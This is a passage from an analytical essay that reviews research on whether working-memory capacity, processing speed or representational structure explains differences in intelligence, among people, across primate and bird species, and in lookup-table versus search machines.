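Part of this overlap may come from the tests. Kyllonen and Christal's reasoning tests included word problems about hours worked, and their memory tests included problems such as "A = B/2; B = C − 4; C = 8", so people who were good at arithmetic had an advantage on both. Motivation matters too. *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* (Chuderski, 2022) cites a study in which the correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.74 after the researchers accounted for motivation, anxiety, openness to experience and age.

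Patricia Carpenter, Marcel Just and Peter Shell explained in 1990 why working memory might matter for Raven's matrices. They worked out which rules each puzzle requires and how many times a person has to apply a rule. The example above needs two rules, one for shapes and one for dots. People made more errors on puzzles that needed more rules, presumably because they had to remember the rules they had found while looking for the next. According to Frischkorn and Oberauer (2021), in *Intelligence test items varying in capacity demands*, the 1990 analysis found that high scorers could keep more goals and rules in mind than low scorers, which is clearly a matter of working memory. High scorers could also find more abstract relations, which may not depend on working memory.

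### The case for speed

People who score well on intelligence tests also tend to be faster on simple tasks, but this correlation is weaker. Schirner, Deco and Ritter (2023), in *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing*, analysed data on 1,176 young adults. Two speed tests correlated with general intelligence at 0.25 and 0.43, so they shared 6% and 18% of its variation. The test with the higher correlation also measures how flexibly people switch between rules.

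The psychologist Arthur Jensen suggested that speed helps because the contents of working memory fade, and faster people finish before they lose their partial results. A more recent theory, which Hagemann and colleagues describe, adds that people can refresh a fading memory by briefly turning their attention to it, so their capacity depends on their speed. Suppose each item lasts two seconds and takes a quarter of a second to refresh. A person who does nothing else can keep eight items in memory, but someone who spends half of the time reasoning can keep only four. If that person were twice as fast, they could keep eight while reasoning.

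Chuderski reports studies in which speed no longer predicted intelligence once the researchers accounted for other abilities. This doesn't refute Jensen, since in his theory speed affects intelligence through memory. A bigger problem for the theory is that psychologists disagree about whether memories fade with time. If memory is limited by interference between items or by a shared resource instead, extra speed might do little to increase how much a person can hold in mind.

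### Reasoning tests with and without a time limit

Chuderski (2013), in *When are fluid intelligence and working memory isomorphic*, tested whether the link between working memory and reasoning depends on the time allowed, using 1,377 participants aged 15 to 46. With a limit of 20 minutes, half the recommended time, working memory accounted for all of the variation in the reasoning factor. With 60 minutes, a practically unlimited time, it accounted for only 38%. Chuderski attributes the difference to people with small working memories using the extra time to learn the kinds of relations in the test, which let them partly catch up. In a second study, a test of how well people discover relations also predicted untimed reasoning scores.

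If this is right, extra time can partly make up for limited capacity. But a strict time limit also changes what the test measures. Chuderski notes that few people under high time pressure attempt the last puzzles, which need the most advanced reasoning.

Gonthier (2023), in *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded*, did not find the same pattern. 295 students solved 18 advanced Raven puzzles with no time limit, a 20-minute limit or a 10-minute limit. Working memory predicted the number of correct answers about equally well in all three groups. Each group had fewer than 100 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but Gonthier notes that other researchers have also failed to replicate Chuderski's result.

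| Time limit | Average time used | Puzzles not reached |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 minutes | Not applicable |
| 20 minutes | 10.1 minutes | 4 of 1,782 |
| 10 minutes | 8.0 minutes | 40 of 1,782 |

The 20-minute limit gave almost everyone enough time, but it still lowered scores by about a third of a standard deviation. An average student in the timed group would have been at about the 36th percentile of the untimed group. Timed students hurried from the first puzzle onwards, were less confident, and did worse even on puzzles where they took as long as the untimed group. A visible clock therefore seems to make people think less well, so the difference between timed and untimed scores reflects more than the effect of having less time.

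### Speeding up the brain with nicotine

Changing a test's time limit doesn't change how fast the brain works. In *Faster, but not smarter*, Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues (2018) tried to change that speed with nicotine, which participants absorbed through the skin. The 47 participants took the tests once with nicotine and once with a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which was which (Schubert, Hagemann and colleagues, *Faster equals smarter*, conference abstract).

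The experimenters measured speed with a memory-scanning task, in which people see a short list of items and then say whether a further item was on it. Nicotine shortened participants' reaction times and the delay before a brain wave called the P3, but it had no statistically significant effect on intelligence test scores. Schubert and colleagues conclude that speed doesn't cause intelligence, and suggest that some structural property of the brain may produce both.

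The evidence is too weak for such a firm conclusion. Nicotine accounted for an estimated 8% of the variation in reaction times and 5% in intelligence scores, after allowing for differences between participants. If nicotine had no effect on intelligence, a result at least this large would occur about 8% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. With 47 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

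Nicotine also affects more than speed. In *Prompt but inefficient*, 24 non-smokers who chewed nicotine gum could detect briefer images, but then took in information more slowly and were worse at ignoring distractions. In *Smoking and Raven IQ*, people scored higher on the advanced Raven test when they smoked, though they knew they were smoking. The 2018 experiment is still better evidence than a correlation, but it tested a small increase in speed mixed with other effects, so it provides little evidence about a brain that runs twice as fast.

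### High scorers take longer on hard problems

Schirner and colleagues also looked at how long people took to solve 24 pattern puzzles similar to Raven's, without a time limit. People with higher intelligence scores gave correct answers faster on the first eight puzzles, but more slowly on the other sixteen, which were harder. The study compared times on each puzzle separately, so high scorers' slower answers can't be explained by their getting further in the test.

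High scorers could have faster brains and still spend longer on a problem. If one person carries out each step 10% faster than another and works 50% longer, they complete 65% more steps. Time spent on a problem depends on persistence and strategy as well as speed. Schirner and colleagues suggest a mechanism based on computer models of 650 participants' brains. In models where activity in different regions was more synchronised, the decision circuits were slower but more accurate, because they accumulated more evidence before deciding.

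Lucky guesses might account for some of the difference. The analysis used only correct answers, and a low scorer who gets a very hard puzzle right may have guessed, which takes little time. But Gonthier's results, which weren't restricted to correct answers, show a similar pattern. When there was no time limit, students with higher ability, larger working memories or more enjoyment of thinking spent longer on the difficult puzzles. Under the 10-minute limit, these differences mostly disappeared.

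### Loading and training working memory

Hagemann and colleagues tested the capacity theory by giving people a second task while they reasoned. Sixty students worked on 18 advanced Raven puzzles while a metronome beat once a second. Fifteen had to say a random digit on every beat, which takes constant attention. Fifteen repeatedly counted from one to four, fifteen pressed four keys in a circle, and fifteen could ignore the metronome. Only saying random digits lowered scores, and it accounted for 15% of the variation between students.

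Another sixty students did the same secondary tasks during three working-memory tests instead of Raven puzzles. The secondary tasks accounted for 32–48% of the variation. Hagemann and colleagues argue that if fluid intelligence were almost the same as working memory capacity, the two effects should have been similar.

The experiment shows that loading working memory can lower reasoning scores, but the 15% is not comparable to the 50–60% from the correlational studies, because it depends on how distracting the secondary task is and how much the students differ in other ways. The second experiment partly addresses this problem because it used the same distractions. However, the letters in its letter test disappeared after three seconds, whereas a Raven puzzle stays on the screen until the person answers. A distracted student can look at the puzzle again instead of having to remember it. This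 could explain some of the gap even if reasoning does depend heavily on working memory.

Researchers have also tried to increase capacity through training. In one well-controlled experiment, people practised comparing each item in a sequence with one they had seen several items earlier. After 20 days their performance on this task had risen by 44%, but they did no better on the advanced Raven test than people who hadn't trained. Hagemann and colleagues also cite an analysis of 87 training studies, which found that training raised scores by about 0.8 standard deviations on the practised tasks, 0.3 on other working-memory tasks and less than 0.1 on tests of reasoning, reading and arithmetic.

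These results are weaker evidence against the capacity theory than they seem. If training raised working memory by 0.3 standard deviations, and reasoning rose by 0.7 standard deviations for each standard deviation of working memory, reasoning would be expected to rise by only about 0.2 standard deviations. The observed gain is smaller than that, but people may have learnt tricks for the memory tests without increasing their working memory.

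### Why comparing easy and hard puzzles doesn't help

Several researchers looked for an easier way to test the capacity theory. They reasoned that if working memory causes differences in Raven scores, it should matter most for the puzzles with the most rules. Nearly all found that working memory correlated about equally with scores on easy and hard puzzles, and some concluded that capacity did not cause the differences.

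Frischkorn and Oberauer showed that this reasoning is wrong. They simulated test-takers whose working memory did affect their answers, running 12,000 simulations for each of three theories of working memory. The correlation could rise, fall or stay about the same as the puzzles got harder.

A simplified version of their model shows why. Suppose a person can hold *c* rules, a puzzle needs *r* rules, and the chance of solving it is

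1/8 + 7/8 × 1 / (1 + e^(−2(*c* − *r*))),

where 1/8 is the chance of guessing correctly among eight options. The table compares someone who can hold two rules with someone who can hold four.

| Rules needed | Chance with *c* = 2 | Chance with *c* = 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | nearly 100% | 10 points |
| 3 | 23% | 90% | 67 points |
| 5 | 13% | 23% | 10 points |

Capacity has the same role in every row, but it makes little difference when nearly everyone solves a puzzle or nearly everyone fails. Smolen and Chuderski had reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *The quadratic relationship between difficulty of intelligence test items* (2015). Frischkorn and Oberauer add that the same problem applies to any other suspected cause, including speed. Researchers need experiments that change one process at a time, or better measures of each process.

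### Items, attention or relations

If working memory limits reasoning, the limit may be control of attention rather than the number of items it can hold. Some psychologists think people with low scores have trouble controlling their attention, so they get distracted and lose track of their goals. This would explain why saying random digits interfered with the Raven puzzles but counting to four didn't. A review by Lee (2026) concludes that the effects of working memory often vary with how much control of attention a task demands, though how closely depends on the kind of task.

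Other results fit this theory less well. Cochrane, Simmering and Green (2019), in *Fluid intelligence is related to capacity in memory as well as attention*, gave 13 tasks to 42 children and 80 adults. Two attention tasks, including following several moving objects at once, predicted Raven scores, but only working memory still predicted them after the researchers controlled for the other ability. Long-term memory may matter as well. In *What's So Special About Working Memory*, a study of 383 people, the best predictor of fluid intelligence was the ability to retrieve things that were no longer in mind. But Chuderski reports that other studies found much weaker links with long-term memory.

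Another theory is that people run out of room for *relations*. "Ann is taller than Beth" and "Beth is taller than Ann" contain the same items and differ only in who has which role. Psychologists call the link between an item and its role a *binding* (unrelated to binding constraints). In the Raven example, the difficulty is keeping track of which shape goes with which number in which place. Nobody has trouble remembering a circle, a square, a triangle and the numbers one to three.

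Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, tested this with lists of words. People made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list. They hardly ever chose a word that hadn't been on it, so they still remembered the words but had lost track of which was which.

Chuderski argues that fluid intelligence may amount to forming the right relations and keeping them stable. As evidence that discovering rules is less important, he cites three experiments in which people learnt the rules of the Raven test beforehand. Working memory predicted scores better than it did without this training in two of the experiments, and about equally well in the third. These results are hard to reconcile with his 2013 study, in which discovering relations helped to explain untimed scores. Discovery may matter when people have plenty of time, and the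 earlier researchers may have tested it under conditions that hid its effect.

Heidelberg University's *The effect of working memory load on intelligence test performance* tested the binding theory by giving 121 people an intelligence test with and without extra load on their working memory, under different time limits. The load lowered their scores by weakening the bindings and making it harder to ignore irrelevant information. A strict time limit did not increase the load's effect, which suggests that time and capacity limited different parts of reasoning.

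In the terms used here, the binding theory still describes a limit on the working store, but the limit is on the number of relations it can hold instead of the number of items. Writing on paper should help with this, because someone who writes "square, 1 dot" in the bottom-left corner no longer has to remember what belongs there. But a person who can't form the relevant relation has nothing to write down, and their limit is closer to one of representational structure.

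### What people do with unlimited time

Gonthier's untimed group comes close to the test that Finney proposed in 1997, in which ordinary people would get unlimited time for hard puzzles. The students answered only about a third of the last six puzzles correctly, compared with the eighth expected from guessing. But they took only 12 minutes on average to finish all 18 puzzles, and they sped up at the end, apparently because they were giving up. The students in Hagemann's experiment who had to say random digits also didn't compensate by spending longer on the puzzles.

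These experiments show that removing the time limit doesn't enable most people to solve the hardest puzzles, but they don't show what people could do if they kept trying. Gonthier mentions a few participants in his laboratory who worked for more than an hour to solve every puzzle. A better test would pay people for each correct answer, let them return to earlier puzzles and give them paper.

Being able to write things down might help people more than extra time. Scientific American reports that people did worse on logic problems when experimenters read them aloud than when the premises stayed on a screen, and that people reasoned much better after learning to draw diagrams. But they also have to know how to divide up a problem. *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood* describes matrix puzzles that researchers redesigned to need little speed or working memory, so that the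 main difficulty was splitting each puzzle into parts. In an example with shapes and dots, a person could work out the shape, write it down and then work out the number of dots. Someone who doesn't think of this could spend the extra time trying to work out the whole answer at once.

### Differences between people and between kinds of mind

Even a complete explanation of why some people score higher than others might not explain why people can do things that dogs can't. Correlations only show the effects of things that vary within the group tested. Nearly everyone who takes a Raven test can speak, so language explains almost none of the differences between their scores, but it could still be a large part of the difference between humans and dogs. De Ribaupierre and Lecerf make the related point that separate traditions in psychology study differences between individuals, between ages and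 between situations. The title of *Binet's Error* goes further, attributing individual differences and changes during development to different mechanisms.

The narrow range of speeds tested also matters. In Manard and colleagues' study, a young adult one standard deviation above average on the code test filled in about 98 symbols, and one a standard deviation below average filled in about 73, a difference in speed of about a third. A weak correlation between speed and intelligence over this range is poor evidence about what would happen to someone who thought a thousand times as fast. Similarly, studying people whose working memories differ by an item or two can't show what a mind with room for a hundred relations would find easy.

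## Apes, monkeys and children on the same tasks

Some psychologists give the same tasks to several species to find out what separates people from other animals. Cantlon and Piantadosi use such comparisons to argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information they can process. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which attribute human intelligence to one special ability, such as grammar, imitation or understanding what others believe. In their view, evolution increased humans' general capacity to process information, which made these abilities possible.

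The theory makes three predictions. Other animals should partly succeed at tasks that supposedly require a uniquely human ability. Species should differ on basic tests of learning and memory, even when there are only a few items to remember. Finally, a gradual increase in capacity should sometimes produce a new kind of behaviour.

Cantlon and Piantadosi define capacity as the amount of information *per unit of time* that a mind can store and pass between its parts, so the increase could have come from more speed, more storage or both. Their theory also doesn't cover why some people are more intelligent than others, so the weak correlation between people's speed and their test scores isn't evidence against it.

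Studies of children also can't show whether capacity or speed matters, because the two increase together. Older children can relate more things to one another, and Cantlon and Piantadosi cite a finding that this accounts for 80% of the improvement between ages three and five in understanding that other people can have false beliefs. But mental addition, mental rotation, memory search and simple movements also speed up during childhood, all along the same curve.

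### Learning a rule and remembering pictures

In one test that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out.

| Learner | Trials needed to reach 90% correct |
|---|---|
| Children aged six | 96 |
| Children aged three to five | 203 |
| Chimpanzees | 2,208 |
| Monkeys | 3,508 |
| Cats and raccoons | Still at chance after 4,800 |

The chimpanzees learned the rule, but they needed about eleven times as many trials as the younger children. A faster brain might not have made up for having fewer trials, because it would still get only one new piece of evidence per trial. The children's upbringing may also have helped, since a four-year-old has usually played many games with rules.

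It's unclear whether the cats and raccoons would ever have learnt the rule. The chimpanzees and monkeys were already doing better than chance after 1,152 trials, so 4,800 trials were a reasonable test, but they don't rule out success after 50,000.

Another test shows a difference in kind more clearly. An animal learns that one of two objects hides food, and then the experimenter switches the food to the other object. Apes learn a general rule for these switches, so they adapt quickly. Prosimians, the group of primates that includes lemurs, can get the right answers with enough practice, but they learn each switch as if it were a new problem.

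Species also differ in how quickly they learn pictures. People can learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, while baboons took three to five years to learn 3,500–5,000 and pigeons needed 700 sessions to learn 1,000. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that human memory holds 50 times as much as a baboon's.

People may not come close to filling their long-term memory, so a larger store may not explain the difference. Cantlon and Piantadosi put human memory at about a billion bits. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, cites an estimate of the brain's storage capacity that is 10,000 times as large. If both figures are roughly right, the slow rate at which people take in information may matter more than how much they can store.

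### What a fourth item makes possible

Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB to explain how a larger capacity can let a species learn new kinds of rules. A learner that can hold only three items has ABA, and needs the fourth to see that AB repeats. Analogies such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also have four parts, so a species whose limit rose from three items to four could start to learn many new kinds of rules at once.

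They tested this idea with a computer model that searches for a short program to generate a sequence. Given abbabbabb, the model might join two b's, put an a in front and repeat the result three times. A program is useful only if it's shorter than the sequence, because otherwise the learner could memorise the sequence instead. As a rough illustration, "repeat AB *n* times" takes four symbols: A, B, the instruction to repeat and the number. The program saves nothing for ABAB, which also has four symbols, but it saves two for ABABAB and 196 for a hundred repetitions of AB. In the model, the learner could generally detect patterns only when it could hold more than four or five items.

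However, some patterns need less memory than this. A learner that knows "after A comes B, and after B comes A" can predict an ABAB sequence of any length while remembering only the last item. ABBA is a better example for Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument. To notice that CDDC and EFFE follow the same pattern, a learner has to compare the fourth item with the first, so it must still remember the first.

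If a learner has room for only three items, each further item may push out an old one. The learner could then lose the first item of the sequence ABBA every time, no matter how often or how fast the sequence was shown. If items fade over time instead, showing them faster could help. According to Cantlon and Piantadosi, monkeys' memories fade about three times as fast as humans', and pigeons' about three times as fast as monkeys'. Showing a monkey the items three times as fast might make up for its faster forgetting, if it could still follow them.

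Language training also suggests a limit on the number of items an ape can handle at once. One study compared a child and a bonobo, both two years old, who had grown up with similar exposure to language. Over nine months the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo could follow "Put the ball on the pine needles", but had trouble with sentences such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

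But the number of items can't be the only limit. Malassis, Dehaene and Fagot (2020), in *Baboons (Papio papio) Process a Context-Free but Not a Context-Sensitive Grammar*, kept the number the same and changed the pattern. Fourteen baboons watched a dot appear at several places on a touchscreen, then had to touch it as it appeared at the same places again. The second half of the sequence reversed the first in one experiment (ABC then CBA) and repeated it in the other (ABC then ABC). The baboons trained on thousands of four-item sequences before they were tested on six-item ones.

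When the dot broke the mirror pattern, the baboons took 439 milliseconds to touch it instead of 420, so they had apparently expected it elsewhere. They didn't slow down when it broke the repeating pattern. People learnt both patterns. Both patterns require remembering the same three places, so the difference must come from how baboons store or retrieve them. Baboons may find the mirror pattern easier because its second half starts with the place they saw most recently. But Malassis and colleagues point out that recency might also explain the result even if the baboons hadn't learnt the pattern, because they had seen the correct fifth place more recently than the incorrect one.

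Researchers have taught some chimpanzees a new way to represent things, one of the changes that could show what Vinge's sped-up dog lacks. Chimpanzees usually fail to match two identical cups with two identical shoes on the basis that the items within each pair are the same. They can succeed after learning tokens for "same" and "different". Cantlon and Piantadosi suggest that a token saves memory by packing a relation into a single item, but it might instead give the chimpanzee a concept that it couldn't otherwise form. Crows have solved simple versions of the task without tokens, so the tokens aren't always necessary.

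### Theorems about small memories

Cantlon and Piantadosi also support their third prediction with results from computer science. One theorem shows that machines whose memory grows more slowly than log log *n* bits, where *n* is the length of the input, can recognise only *regular* patterns. These patterns need a fixed number of memory states however long the input is. Alternating A's and B's form a regular pattern, but a string of A's followed by an equal number of B's does not, because the machine has to keep count. The threshold is low, since log log *n* is less than five even for an input of a billion symbols.

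This shows that a small increase in memory can produce a new kind of ability, but the theorem doesn't separate humans from chimpanzees. It applies to memory that grows with the input, and a brain has a fixed amount. Strictly speaking, both species can recognise only regular patterns without external memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi note that people struggle with sentences such as "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed". Humans can follow longer and more deeply nested patterns than chimpanzees, but the theorem doesn't give the amount of extra memory this takes. Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite the 1965 theorem behind Williams's result on linear memory, but that theorem has the same limitation.

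The last example is artificial neural networks, some of which do better than chance on certain tasks only when they have billions of parameters. Larger networks also perform more operations for each answer, so their success can't be attributed to storage alone. Sudden improvement may also come from the way a test is scored. If a task needs ten correct steps in a row, raising the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the rate for the whole task from 11% to 60%.

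### Memory for order

Stefano Ghirlanda, Johan Lind and Magnus Enquist propose a different explanation for the gap between humans and other animals, which is that only humans remember the order of events faithfully. When another animal sees a green light and then a red one, it keeps a separate, fading trace of each. The red trace is stronger because it's more recent, but nothing records that green came first, so the animal can easily confuse green-red with red-red. In this report's terms, this is a limit on representational structure, and a larger store of the same kind wouldn't remove it.

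They based this hypothesis on more than 100 experiments with 14 species of birds and mammals, none of them great apes. In *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023) then tested bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are. They first measured how long two bonobos could remember a single colour. One, Kanzi, picked the matching colour 85% of the time with no delay, 71% after two seconds, 58% after five and 55% after ten. Guessing would give 50%. The other bonobo did about the same as Kanzi.

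In the main experiment, four bonobos saw a screen turn one of two colours, A or B, for a second, and then the same colour or the other one for a second. To get food, they had to press the left button after AB and the right button after BA, AA or BB. They averaged about 2,370 trials each, and in the last 120 they were still right only about half the time on every sequence. Five students averaged 79% correct after about 22 trials.

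More time on the same task clearly wasn't helping the bonobos, but it isn't clear that they failed because they couldn't remember the order. Half of the trials were AB, and the other three sequences made up a sixth each. A bonobo could have been right on 83% of trials, all except BB, by ignoring the first colour and pressing left after B and right after A. This rule takes almost no memory, and none for order. The bonobos didn't discover even this rule, so part of their difficulty was probably working out what the task was about. The students could have reached the required 80% by the same rule, although nobody doubts that adults can tell AB from BA.

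Kanzi scored 61–63% on each of the four sequences over the whole experiment, but this doesn't show memory for order either. After a mistake, the same sequence was repeated until the bonobo chose correctly, and Lind and colleagues included these repeats in the scores. An ape that guessed on each new sequence and switched buttons after each mistake would score 67%.

A further test of the fading-trace theory was inconclusive. Two bonobos saw two pictures in a row and then picked one of them from a set of four. They chose the more recent picture about three-quarters of the time, which fits the theory. The theory also implies that showing a picture for longer should leave a stronger trace, but the bonobos' choices didn't vary systematically with how long they saw each picture.

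Language experiments are hard to reconcile with the strongest form of the hypothesis. The bonobo that had trouble with the peas and sweet potatoes could distinguish "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", which differ only in word order. Bonobos may be able to use order when it has an obvious meaning.

### A tube, a towel and a reward

Reindl, Seed and colleagues (2025), in *Humans may not have a uniquely enhanced sequence memory*, designed a task in which order matters for a physical reason. An experimenter drops two items in turn into an upright tube that the participant can't see into. If the first is a balled-up paper towel and the second is a reward, the towel blocks the tube and catches the reward. A reward dropped first falls through into an inaccessible box below. Two towels or two rewards also leave no reward in the tube. The participant then chooses between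 the tube and a smaller but certain reward.

In the causal version, the experimenter turns the tube over and any reward inside falls out. In the other version, the experimenter opens a separate box, which contains a reward only if the towel went in first. The order predicts the reward equally well in both versions, but only the causal version has a physical reason for the link.

Reindl and colleagues tested 13 chimpanzees, 24 capuchin monkeys, 23 squirrel monkeys, 77 adults and 239 children aged three to eleven. Adults chose correctly in 81% of the causal trials and 69% of those without a causal connection, compared with 78% and 52% for children. In the non-causal trials, children showed little improvement until they were eleven. The adults had only twelve test trials, and just four of the 77 met the standard for having learnt the task.

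Seven chimpanzees passed the training, five in the causal version and two in the other. Three of the five completed the planned 300 test trials without passing. The experimenters continued, and one chimpanzee, Masindi, passed after 324 trials. Neither of the two in the other version finished the test, so the study can't show whether the causal connection helped chimpanzees. Masindi was also the youngest chimpanzee, which may have made her more attentive. No monkeys took the final test, because nearly all of them failed the training.

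Masindi learnt much faster than Lind's bonobos, which had failed after more than 2,000 trials. But she was one animal of a different species, and she watched a person handle real food, while the bonobos saw colours on a screen. Reindl and colleagues acknowledge that the task also demands self-control and general memory, that a large gap between humans and chimpanzees remains, and that they haven't refuted the sequence-memory hypothesis.

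Masindi may not have needed to remember the order. An ape that understands the tube can imagine the towel blocking it and then the reward landing on top. After each step, it has to remember only what is in the tube now. Success on the causal version might therefore show that an ape can remember the current situation instead of the order. This would still matter, because it would mean that a suitable representation can make up for an animal's limited memory.

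### Ayumu and the practised humans

The results of a young chimpanzee called Ayumu seem to contradict the claim that humans have the larger working memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported in 2007 that he could remember the positions of briefly displayed numbers better than university students. Five numerals appeared at different places on a screen before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in numerical order. According to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*, Ayumu and the students both scored about 80% when they saw the numerals for 650 milliseconds. At 210 milliseconds, Ayumu still scored nearly 80%, but the students fell to 40%.

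With the extra 440 milliseconds, the students caught up. On this task, then, Ayumu took in the numerals faster than people did, but he didn't remember more of them than people could. He had also practised for many sessions, while the students hadn't practised at all. Silberberg and Kearns (2009), in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, let two people practise, and both became as accurate as Ayumu. In a later experiment, two practised students did substantially better than him.

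In *Primate Memory*, Matsuzawa (2021) replies that no human has ever matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy with nine numerals. His claim is about a different version of the task, in which the numerals stay visible until the player touches the first one, so each player decides how long to look. People usually need ten to twenty seconds to memorise all nine. Both claims can be true, because people can do what Ayumu does, but more slowly.

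Matsuzawa also reports that a noise once distracted Ayumu after five numerals had disappeared. Ten seconds later, Ayumu turned back and touched the squares in the right order. The bonobos had almost forgotten a single colour after the same delay. One incident isn't much evidence, but it suggests that an ape's memory can last longer for familiar symbols than for arbitrary colours.

Lind and colleagues exclude Ayumu's task from their hypothesis because all the numerals appear at once. Ayumu has to put them in order, but doesn't have to remember the order in which they appeared. Cantlon and Piantadosi consider his performance unusual. They note that chimpanzees were less accurate than people when tested with six numerals, and that they do much worse at finding matching pairs of cards.

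Researchers still disagree about how many items a chimpanzee can hold in working memory. *On the working memory of humans and great apes* (Read, Manrique and Walker, 2022) estimates two, give or take one, compared with seven for humans, and puts chimpanzees level with children of four or five. The figure of seven includes the benefit of memory strategies, and many psychologists put the basic human limit at about four. The Conversation's *Chimpanzees' working memory is remarkably similar to our own* describes a task in which the best chimpanzees remembered at least four items and performed like seven-year-olds. The gap between chimpanzees and humans could be anything from five items to none, depending on the task and how items are counted.

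### Crows and the size of the brain

Brain size doesn't explain these results in any simple way. Hofman gives typical brain weights of 22 grams for a squirrel monkey, 95 for a macaque, 420 for a chimpanzee and 1,350 for a human. Crows have much smaller brains than macaques, but Balakhonov and Rose (2017) found in *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* that the two have about the same working memory capacity.

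Balakhonov and Rose trained two carrion crows, each weighing about half a kilogram, for ten months. A crow saw two to five coloured squares, which disappeared briefly and came back with one colour changed, and it had to peck the changed square. The crows were right about 95% of the time with two squares, 82% with three, 76% with four and 57% with five. Balakhonov and Rose estimate the crows' capacity at about four items, the same as for macaques on a nearly identical test. Estimates from other methods are only two items for macaques and one or two for pigeons, so comparisons are reliable only when the animals do the same task.

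Cantlon and Piantadosi explain the crows' ability by the density of neurons in their brains, which they describe as similar to that in primates. This can't be the whole explanation, because a crow's brain is smaller than a macaque's and would have fewer neurons at the same density. The crows' performance might also depend on how their neurons connect. Crows and macaques that can hold four coloured squares in memory still lack the abilities of a human who can hold about as many.

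A larger brain can also lose some speed. In larger brains, the connections between distant regions take up a greater share of the space. According to Hofman, white matter, which consists mostly of these connections, makes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. In a primate with a brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, roughly twice the human size, it would make up about half. Signals would also have farther to travel. Hofman predicts that processing power would peak at about 3,500 cubic centimetres and that further growth would make the brain less efficient.

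## Stored answers against search: lookup tables and board-game programs

Programmers can give a machine a larger memory without changing the rest of it, which nobody can do with a crow. They can store more answers in advance, or have the machine work out more of them when needed, and compare the results.

*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, a 1981 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, describes a machine that converses by looking up stored replies, with almost no computation. A large team of programmers first lists every conversation that people could type in an hour and in which the machine's side makes sense. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. It repeats this after each further remark, using the conversations that match everything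 typed so far.

Unlike a lookup table, Levin's universal search stores almost nothing. It divides its time among all possible programs, giving each about half as much time as a program one bit shorter, until one produces an answer that passes a test. If a suitable program is *l* bits long and takes *t* steps, the search takes about 2^*l* × *t* steps.

Neither a lookup table nor universal search could add two 40-digit numbers in practice. Each number has 10^40 possible values, so a table of all the sums would need 10^80 entries, about as many as there are atoms in the observable universe. If a program for column addition takes 200 bits, or 25 typed characters, universal search would need at least 2^200, or about 1.6 × 10^60, steps. That would take about 5 × 10^34 years at a billion billion steps a second, and the search would also need a way to recognise the right sum. A schoolchild who has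 memorised the hundred sums of single digits can add the numbers in 40 steps, remembering one carried digit at a time.

### How much table replaces a step

In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who can't add but has a book of instructions. People outside the room pass in lists of twenty 10-digit numbers and expect the sum back. A book that lists every answer would need 10^200 entries. A pamphlet with the hundred single-digit sums and four short procedures is enough to work out any of these answers. Adding one digit to a running total takes three look-ups, so adding ten columns of twenty digits takes 600 look-ups.

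Levesque also considers larger tables, which handle several digits at once. With the same procedure throughout, the numbers are:

| Digits handled at once | Entries in the table | Look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 600 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 10 | 10^20 | 60 |
| The whole list | 10^200 | 1 |

Handling twice as many digits at once halves the number of look-ups but squares the size of the table. The first reductions in steps therefore need little storage, but each further reduction needs far more. According to Levesque, a table of 10^20 entries was about the largest anyone could build when he was writing.

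### Whether a table can be intelligent

Block concluded that his machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever reply. In his view, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. He compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other. The moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that this person is good at chess. Block thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

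Levesque agrees that a person who looks up the total in the full list isn't adding. But no such list can exist, so anyone who reliably gets the totals right must be taking the numbers apart and combining partial results, which he counts as addition. On this view, the important difference is compression. The pamphlet covers 10^200 cases in a few pages, and one more page would extend it to lists of any length, while the full list doesn't cover 11-digit numbers.

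This makes Block's machine a poor guide to real ones, though it doesn't refute his argument, which needs the machine only to be possible in principle. If the person makes 30 remarks in the hour and chooses each from only 1,000 sentences, the table needs replies for 1,000^30, or 10^90, different conversations. Scott Aaronson's essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) points out that the table's size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. To use the table as an argument against machine intelligence in general, one would have to show that every program that passes the test is similarly inefficient. Language models can now converse sensibly for an hour with at most some trillions of stored numbers, which is strong evidence that not every such program is.

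### Dennett on speed

Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, argues that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He imagines two machines that run the same program, one a million times slower because it is made of beer cans and string. Only the fast one could guide a body through the world. Dennett would say that the fast machine literally has a mind, but not that the slow one does.

He is concerned with speed relative to the surroundings. If every important event happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing. His argument works well for tasks with deadlines, such as driving or conversation, but not for tasks like proving a theorem, which the beer-can computer would eventually complete too. In the terms used here, he shows that speed affects reach in practice.

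Dennett also guessed that only an organic brain would be fast enough to produce clever behaviour in real time. He cited an estimate that the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. A single data-centre chip can now perform about 10^15 simple operations a second, so this part of his case is much weaker.

Block's table would fail Dennett's test as well. If it used every atom in the observable universe, a signal could take billions of years to reach the right entry.

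### What a chess program stores and what it works out

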